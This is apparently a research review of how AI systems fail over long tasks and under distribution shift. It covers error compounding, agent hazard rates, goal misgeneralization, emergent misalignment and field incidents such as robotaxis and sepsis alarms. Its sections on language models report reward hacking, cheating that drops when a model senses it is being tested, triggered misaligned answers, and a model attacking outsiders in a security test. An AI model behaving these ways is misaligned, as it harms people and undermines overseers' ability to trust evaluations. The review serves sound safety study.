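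Self-conditioning differs from the failure of the car at the edge of the road, because the model can still add. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Models also rely on this tendency to continue patterns when they learn from correct examples in a prompt.

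Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. Their reasoning from earlier turns also disappears from the text, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns also helped Gemma 3 12B, a model without reasoning, but this only suits tasks like keeping a running total, where only the latest state matters. Prompting models to check their earlier totals was less useful. It helped Gemma models at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made mistakes while checking.

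Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps. Without writing out its working, even DeepSeek-V3 could handle only a few numbers. These counts are from 2025, so newer models can probably manage more.

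Self-conditioning may also matter in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs and judged that some failures resembled self-conditioning, because the model kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. These made up about 20% of failures in answering research questions, 48% in household tasks in a text-based world and 33% in online shopping. The estimates are rough, since a model may repeat an action because it doesn't know what else to try.

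### A wrong value that stays wrong

A mistake can ruin the rest of a task even if it doesn't make new mistakes more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its earlier numbers to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each new step was correct given the one before, but every number after the change was wrong, as in the worst case for imitation learning.

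When a message before each record gave the last correct number, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. This corresponds to a small *u*, because a mistake affects only a step or two instead of the rest of the task.

Errors also arose when no one altered the answers. Adding irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every 400-step run, although the model handled the records about as well as before. In a 200-step version, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text, but in none when the correct count was given after the text. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable: of 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct to the end and five never recovered. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and a real system may not have such a program.

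*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a harder test, in which one wrong value spoils the result. The open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a short code, through 196 calls to simple tools. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, it would finish correctly only 14% of the time. With the best-performing provider, it was right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per call.

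That figure leaves out 71 runs that never produced a code. Some were development runs that the researchers had stopped, but nearly half of the 71 ended within the first 24 calls. Seven of the longer runs made the same error, skipping exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64, and none of the successful runs did. A formula that assumes independent errors at a constant rate can't describe these failures.

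Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input, whereas the Qwen3 models didn't need theirs. Putting the same text in the visible part of the answer didn't help. The model apparently needed its reasoning to be in the format it had learned in training, so a change of format alone could end a run within a couple of dozen calls.

### Do agents become safer as a task goes on?

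An AI agent is a model that works through a task by using tools and reacting to the results. METR, a research organisation, tests agents on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. Counting the agent's own steps would be misleading because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

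Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. An agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks.

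If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task (a constant hazard), the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% on 12-hour tasks, but the measured rate was above 20%.

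In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed position after seeing another researcher's analysis of the METR data. That analysis used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

success rate at length *t* = exp(−(*t*/*a*)*ᵏ*)

The number *a* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls during a task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted values of *k* were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 35% of the time on two-hour tasks, compared with 25% if the hazard were constant. But to succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks of about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard.

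A falling hazard would help on long tasks, because an agent that survived the first few hours would be increasingly unlikely to fail. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that the hazard falls, because the same curve can arise from differences in difficulty between tasks even if it doesn't.

For example, suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that its hazard on each kind is constant. If it completes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, its overall success rate at one hour is 50%. At two hours it completes 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, so nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks. A constant hazard for all tasks would have given 25%. The hazard therefore seems to fall sharply, even though the agent hasn't become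 more reliable on any task.

Running each task twice helps to separate the explanations. The table compares three that all give 50% at one hour and 41% at two.

| Explanation | Both runs of a one-hour task succeed |
|---|---|
| All tasks equally difficult, hazard falls | 25% |
| Half easy and half hard, hazard constant | 41% |
| 47% impossible and the rest easy, hazard rises | 47% |

If all tasks are equally difficult, the probability that two runs both succeed is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. In the mixed case, it is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², or 41%. One run of a two-hour task has the same success rate, because with a constant hazard, two separate hours carry the same risk as two hours in a row. In the last case, the agent completes 94% of the possible tasks at one hour and 77% at two, whereas a constant hazard would give 88% at two hours.

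Zhao turned this into a general test, which finds the task length at which one run succeeds as often as two runs both succeed at the original length. If that length is twice the original, the hazard is constant. If it is more than twice the original, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if it is less than twice, the hazard rises. For a Weibull hazard, that length is 2 to the power 1/*k* times the original.

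Zhao applied the test to METR's two public data releases and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. These models were as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a task only about 18% to 35% longer. They tended to solve a given task either nearly every time or almost never. If longer tasks are simply extensions of shorter ones, such an agent has something close to a threshold length beyond which it fails, similar to the noise threshold for a single image.

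The newer release gave weaker results. The 95% interval excluded a constant or falling hazard for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all tasks, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The two releases also share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent check.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Repeated runs of the same task must be independent. If a server fault made several runs fail together, the hazard would seem to rise, so for the older release Zhao relied on pairs of runs started at different times. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and METR's type of curve must fit the success rates. The hardest assumption to defend is that a two-hour task is just a longer one-hour task. METR never tested the same task at two lengths, so an apparently rising hazard may only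 mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

Even failure rates measured at each step can mislead when they combine different cases. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents up to 20 chances to take a small reward early instead of waiting for a larger one. About 6% took it at the first step, and fewer than 1% of those remaining did so at a typical later step. But these figures combine eight families of models and several assigned personalities, so the rate may have fallen only because the most impatient agents took the reward at the first step.

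Serval found the opposite pattern in another part of the ledger task, where the model had to notice when a record's code had appeared before. The model's hazard rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Part of the rise came from harder questions, because the most widely separated repeats could occur only late in the task. The model also mistook new codes for old ones once in the first half and 39 times in the second.

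### When mistakes multiply and when they die out

Simple arithmetic shows how feedback can make a gradual change abrupt. Suppose each mistake causes an average of *g* further mistakes, each of which causes *g* more. The total from one original mistake is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

This comes to 2 mistakes if *g* is 0.5, 5 if it is 0.8 and 20 if it is 0.95. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and mistakes multiply until nearly every step is wrong. If worsening conditions raised *g* steadily from 0.5 to 1, the system would seem to cope with most of the change and then fail quickly. The experiment with rewritten histories suggests that *g* was above zero for ordinary language models and close to zero for the Qwen3 reasoning models, but nobody has measured how *g* changes as outside conditions worsen.

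Correction limits the damage when a system carries a wrong value forward. If the system repairs the value with probability *r* at each step, the value stays wrong for an average of 1/*r* steps. If one new error occurs per thousand steps and *r* is 0.5, about 0.2% of steps are wrong, however long the task. Without repair, 37% of the steps in a 1,000-step task are wrong.

A model can correct an earlier mistake only if it has information that the mistake hasn't corrupted. If it checks its running total only against its previous total, it will confirm the error, but a record kept by a separate program can reveal it. Splitting a task into separate parts keeps old mistakes out of later steps, but it can also remove the context needed to notice them. *LEAD* (2026) tries to limit the spread of mistakes while keeping enough context to catch them. It works in short stretches, looks a few steps ahead,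 and combines predictions from overlapping stretches.

An agent can also go back to a point before the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved copies of both the agent's text history and its working environment, so that the agent could try again from an earlier state with information from the failed attempt. Both have to be restored because the mistake can remain in either the history or the files. This method raised success rates on long engineering tasks.

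Returning to an earlier saved state works only while the effects of a mistake stay inside the environment the system controls. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside that environment. A saved copy could restore the account's name, but it couldn't take back the message.

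## Skilled behaviour that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions

An agent can act competently and still do the wrong thing because it learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in agents that learn from rewards. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent scores badly under distribution shift because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training. They distinguish this from a loss of skill, where the agent no longer does anything sensible.

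*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its skill under one change in conditions and skilfully pursued the wrong goal under another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before but followed the bot and lost points. Moving at random would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result worse.

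Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, for example after a little retraining. They also apply the term to image classifiers, such as one that detects snow instead of wolves. For a classifier, "wrong goal" means little more than "shortcut". The term is more useful for agents, which can skilfully pursue the wrong goal over many steps.

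### The CoinRun experiment

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward, and it was always at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

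*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. An agent running through a level often hits the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, so the trained agent's score is not good evidence of a partial loss of ability. According to the paper, the trained agent's small lead plausibly came only from avoiding monsters and lava and from getting stuck less often. If the baseline shows how often accidents happen, the trained agent got the coin in only about 8% of the levels where luck would not have been enough (3.63 out of 44.5 percentage points). Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, and the agent's scores barely changed.

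These results suggest very different curves for skill and aim as the coin moves farther from the end of the level. Skill, the share of levels in which the agent gets past the obstacles, stays flat because moving the coin doesn't move the obstacles. Aim is the share of levels in which the agent heads for a coin that isn't on its path to the end. It can't be measured when the coin is at the end, because running to the coin and running to the end are then the same thing, but it is close to zero once the two are apart. An ordinary accuracy curve counts all the coins collected, including those the agent happens to run into, so it mixes skill, aim and luck.

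The agent's critic, the part of its network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave no warning that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found no discernible difference between the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, so they would have been highest just after the agent had missed the coin.

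The two parts of the network had learned different wrong goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall.

### Does the wrong goal appear all at once?

There is a simple argument that such failures must be abrupt. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, the rewards can't distinguish between them, a case of underspecification. An agent that has learned the wrong goal performs perfectly until the goals call for different behaviour, and then it fails completely, with no loss of skill to signal the change.

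Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put part of this argument into mathematics. Let scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the goals separate. An agent that pursues the wrong goal can still get the best possible score on all the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. Training never finds the perfect agent, and if it stops within ε of the best score and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at an agent with the wrong goal. Now suppose that the goals separate in a share β of the levels the agent meets in use, and that pursuing the wrong goal can cost more than *C* in each of them. Then

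loss in use > β × *C*

With α at 0.005, ε at 0.01 and *C* at 0.8, the agent loses at most half a point out of 100 in training. In use, it can lose more than 8 points if β is 0.1, 40 if it is 0.5 and 72 if it is 0.9. On each level the agent's result changes abruptly from success to failure, but its average loss grows linearly as such levels become more common. An operator would see a sudden drop in average performance only if the conditions that separate the goals arrived all at once. The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how often it will.

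Trained agents have pursued the wrong goal in only some of the situations where it differs from the intended one, although the argument also assumes they do so in all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, usually in the top left corner, and tested them on 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. The larger the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the more test positions the agents succeeded at. A single agent could therefore find the cheese in some positions and miss it in others.

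Agents can also learn a goal between the right one and the wrong one. In a game by Shah and colleagues, agents earned points by collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect themselves from monsters. Agents trained on short games, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in long games after the monsters were gone. They did this more than agents trained on long games, but less than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

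Another of their examples does show a sudden change. They gave the language model Gopher ten dialogues about expressions with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks for each value and then gives the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The dialogues fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first", which differ only when nothing is missing.

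Agents also have a chance to learn the difference between the right and wrong goals if the two separate in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried much smaller shares on three maze tasks. The table shows roughly how often the goals had to separate before ordinary training produced the right one.

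| Task | Wrong goal | Share of training levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run to the right-hand end | 2% (the smallest share tried) |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys instead of opening chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents remained skilful but pursued the wrong goal. Agents can therefore learn the wrong goal even when thousands of training examples distinguish it from the intended one.

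Whether agents pursue the wrong goal also depends on how far apart the goals are in training. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each CoinRun level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found a more gradual change in mazes, where they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around one corner and enlarged the region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

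Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that favour levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice on those levels. The strongest method worked on all three maze tasks, even when the intended and unintended goals differed in only one level in 100,000. But it used the exact best possible score for every level, which is seldom available in practice. On the keys and chests task, it did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated scores.

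### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour in language models

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks in which every answer contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for example praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from the other failures in this report because fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a long conversation that weakens a model's safeguards changes only its input. The part relevant to distribution shift is how the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on the prompt.

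How often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers depends a great deal on whether the prompt resembles the fine-tuning data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o in the original study rose from 20% to 65% when the researchers changed the questions to evoke a coding context.

Dubiński and colleagues then trained models on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked these models eight general questions, with and without an instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string.

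| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that the ordinary conversations had solved the problem. The averages also don't show how results differed between questions. On some, misbehaviour appeared abruptly once the share of insecure code passed a certain point, and on others it peaked at a middle share.

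The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

### Misbehaviour and distance from the fine-tuning data

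Tests with and without a cue measure behaviour at only two distances from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a graded measure of distance instead. Before fine-tuning, they averaged a model's internal activity across the fine-tuning prompts. A test prompt's distance is how much the model's activity on it differs from that average. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 822 chat prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

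Harmfulness fell with distance in all 12 combinations of model and fine-tuning data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always falls as distance grows, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data but not its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut the share of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven across questions, and that it could be partly predicted from the original model's activity.

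The correlation probably makes the decline look smoother than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and used the layer of each network that gave the best result. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a decline is gradual or abrupt, because it measures only how consistently one quantity falls as the other rises.

Misbehaviour changed much less smoothly on individual prompts. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which left its meaning almost unchanged. The average harmfulness of the answers had a spread of 52 to 74 points across versions of a question, depending on the model. Distance from the fine-tuning data predicted almost none of this variation. So although misbehaviour declines on average as prompts become less like that data, a trivial change to one prompt can still turn it on or off.

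People may also be unable to guess what will trigger this behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. Every training prompt included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which was supposed to stop the model from adopting the character in general. In tests that kept the format, most of the copies almost never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of the words.

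### Safe in conversation, unsafe as an agent

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar gap in a more realistic setting. Their models had learned reward hacking in Anthropic's production training environments. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks the answers. The models had also become misaligned more broadly.

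The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. For example, if a model had misbehaved in 20% of agentic tests before the safety training, it could still misbehave in up to 14% of them afterward.

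Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy in which developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed, so that the model doesn't come to associate it with bad behaviour in general. It reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study, and the company has begun to use it in training Claude. The instruction about unexpected characters was also an inoculation prompt, and it became a trigger itself. Dubiński and colleagues found that triggers were weaker, but did not disappear, when models trained on their own answers or on written-out reasoning, as Anthropic's models did.

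A model's answers about its conduct can also fail to predict what it does as an agent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a security test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack outsiders. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

### How common and how coherent is it?

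One objection is that emergent misalignment is rare outside experiments designed to produce it. Most of the rates come from eight hand-picked questions and from fine-tuning on far more bad data than a developer would knowingly use. Further training on ordinary data also reduces it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, even with the coding cue. Rates also vary between models. When the fine-tuning prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, a matching cue later produced misaligned answers 7.1% of the time in GPT-4.1 but 0.3% in GPT-4o.

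Dubiński and colleagues accept that their experiments are small and artificial, but reply that real training data also mix a few bad examples with many good ones. Standard tests missed the misbehaviour under those conditions. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the misbehaviour isn't confined to the eight questions. On 2,000 randomly chosen chat prompts, four models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average harmfulness of 27.7 out of 100. Some of that harmfulness may be the behaviour they were trained on, since a model that gives insecure code in reply to a programming request has not generalized to anything new.

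A second dispute is whether the misbehaviour amounts to a coherent character or goal. The misaligned answers make sense individually, because researchers usually exclude garbled replies. But Li and colleagues reject the popular explanation that the model has taken on an evil persona. When they instructed unmodified models to be evil, harmfulness showed no consistent relation to distance from the fine-tuning data. They also tested the effect of removing patterns of activity associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own pattern reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

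Dubiński and colleagues point out that once a cue triggers the misbehaviour, it spreads to harmful advice, extreme views and deception on unrelated subjects. They suggest that models learn personas that depend on context. That explanation fits much of the evidence from Li and colleagues, but a persona that a few random tokens can switch on or off is much less stable than the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right. Emergent misalignment is better evidence that a model can misbehave competently in some contexts than that it has acquired a new goal.

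Recent models also often recognise tests, so their behaviour in tests may not carry over to use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In a quick and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed (57% to 53%). Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) notes that 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 were scored as showing that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic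 gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

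## Reports from systems in use

Systems in use meet shifts that no tester planned. Reports on these events describe real consequences and cover the whole system, including the people who receive its warnings and take over when it fails. They are much weaker evidence about whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. Investigators can't increase the fog on a public road step by step, and they hear about the drives that ended in a crash but not the ones that went well. Without a count of all foggy drives, nine crashes in fog could mean that a system fails on one such drive in a thousand or one in ten million.

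### Robotaxis in a power cut

During a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

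Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe, which is a mild form of abstention. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes a statement in which Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion. A failure rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 crossings without matching counts of requests and stalled cars.

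Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, each request takes a worker one minute to answer, and a car stands still until it gets a reply. The workers can answer at most 20 requests a minute.

| Each moving car asks for help every | Cars standing still, on average | Average time to get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | about 10 | 1 minute |
| 60 minutes | about 18 | 1 minute |
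| 40 minutes | about 200 | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | about 600 | 30 minutes |

In the last row, the number of moving cars settles at 400, because 400 cars each requesting help every 20 minutes produce the 20 requests a minute that the workers can handle. The other 600, most of the fleet, are stuck waiting, even though no car in this example makes a driving error and the need for help rises smoothly.

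If cars need help for unrelated reasons on an ordinary day, and an average of about 10 need it at any moment, 20 workers would be too few well under 1% of the time. During a power cut, many cars need help for the same reason, so this estimate no longer holds.

The same event can also weaken the fallback, which is help from remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and stresses the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff. In its statement, Waymo blamed the number of requests, though both problems may have contributed. Stopped cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately.

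As the blackout continued, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It has since begun an update that alerts cars when an outage covers a whole region, which should let them rely more on the four-way-stop rule and request help less often. IoT Insider reports that Waymo traced the problem to procedures from its early deployment, when it presumably had far fewer cars. The update deals with power cuts, but an earthquake or flood could also cause a whole fleet to request help at the same time.

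### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes by itself, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added software to warn the driver when the cameras' view became too poor. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

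NHTSA had identified nine crashes by the time it closed the first stage of its investigation into Tesla's FSD in March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes in Tesla's replies, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

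A short delay in the warning can turn a safe stop into a serious crash. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared). The car needs about 97 metres to stop. If the warning comes 80 metres before the obstacle, the car hits it at about 55 km/h, and if it comes at 50 metres, at about 92 km/h. The distance at which cameras can see an obstacle might shrink gradually as fog thickens, but the outcome would still change abruptly.

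The investigation's findings don't show whether the cameras' performance fell gradually or suddenly. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked for data that would help answer this, including how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage.

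How a system warns its driver matters as well as when. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its letter, NHTSA asked why, and noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA also listed public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether they imply more ability than the system has.

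A detector that warns earlier, in only slight haze, will also produce more false alarms. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had affected how often the system recognised real problems.

Tesla started work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis was that the new detector might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the improved detector or in which cars.

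The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3.2 million vehicles. Opening this stage does not establish that the alleged defect exists. The July letter gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. The count of nine crashes may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling made relevant cases hard to identify. The regulator has also asked for the monthly distance driven with FSD, which it would need to calculate a crash rate. Comparing the rates in fog and clear weather would also require Tesla to separate the distance driven in each.

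### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of developing it. The model uses logistic regression, a simpler statistical method than a neural network, so the case is evidence about how hospitals notice that a model is failing, not about how neural networks degrade.

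*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores that Epic's sepsis model gave during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC (the chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without) was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of sepsis cases.

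Not all of this gap came from distribution shift. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, who led the research, as saying Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model could therefore score well by recognising cases clinicians had already spotted.

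Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of timing on 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
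| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row describes the same model at the same hospital. Before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, when a warning would have been most useful, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop could come from having less information about a patient early on, but the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions partly reflected the clinicians' suspicions.

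According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. But there is no evidence that it worked well in Michigan and then declined. It was probably weak from the start, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before the 2021 study made the weakness widely known.

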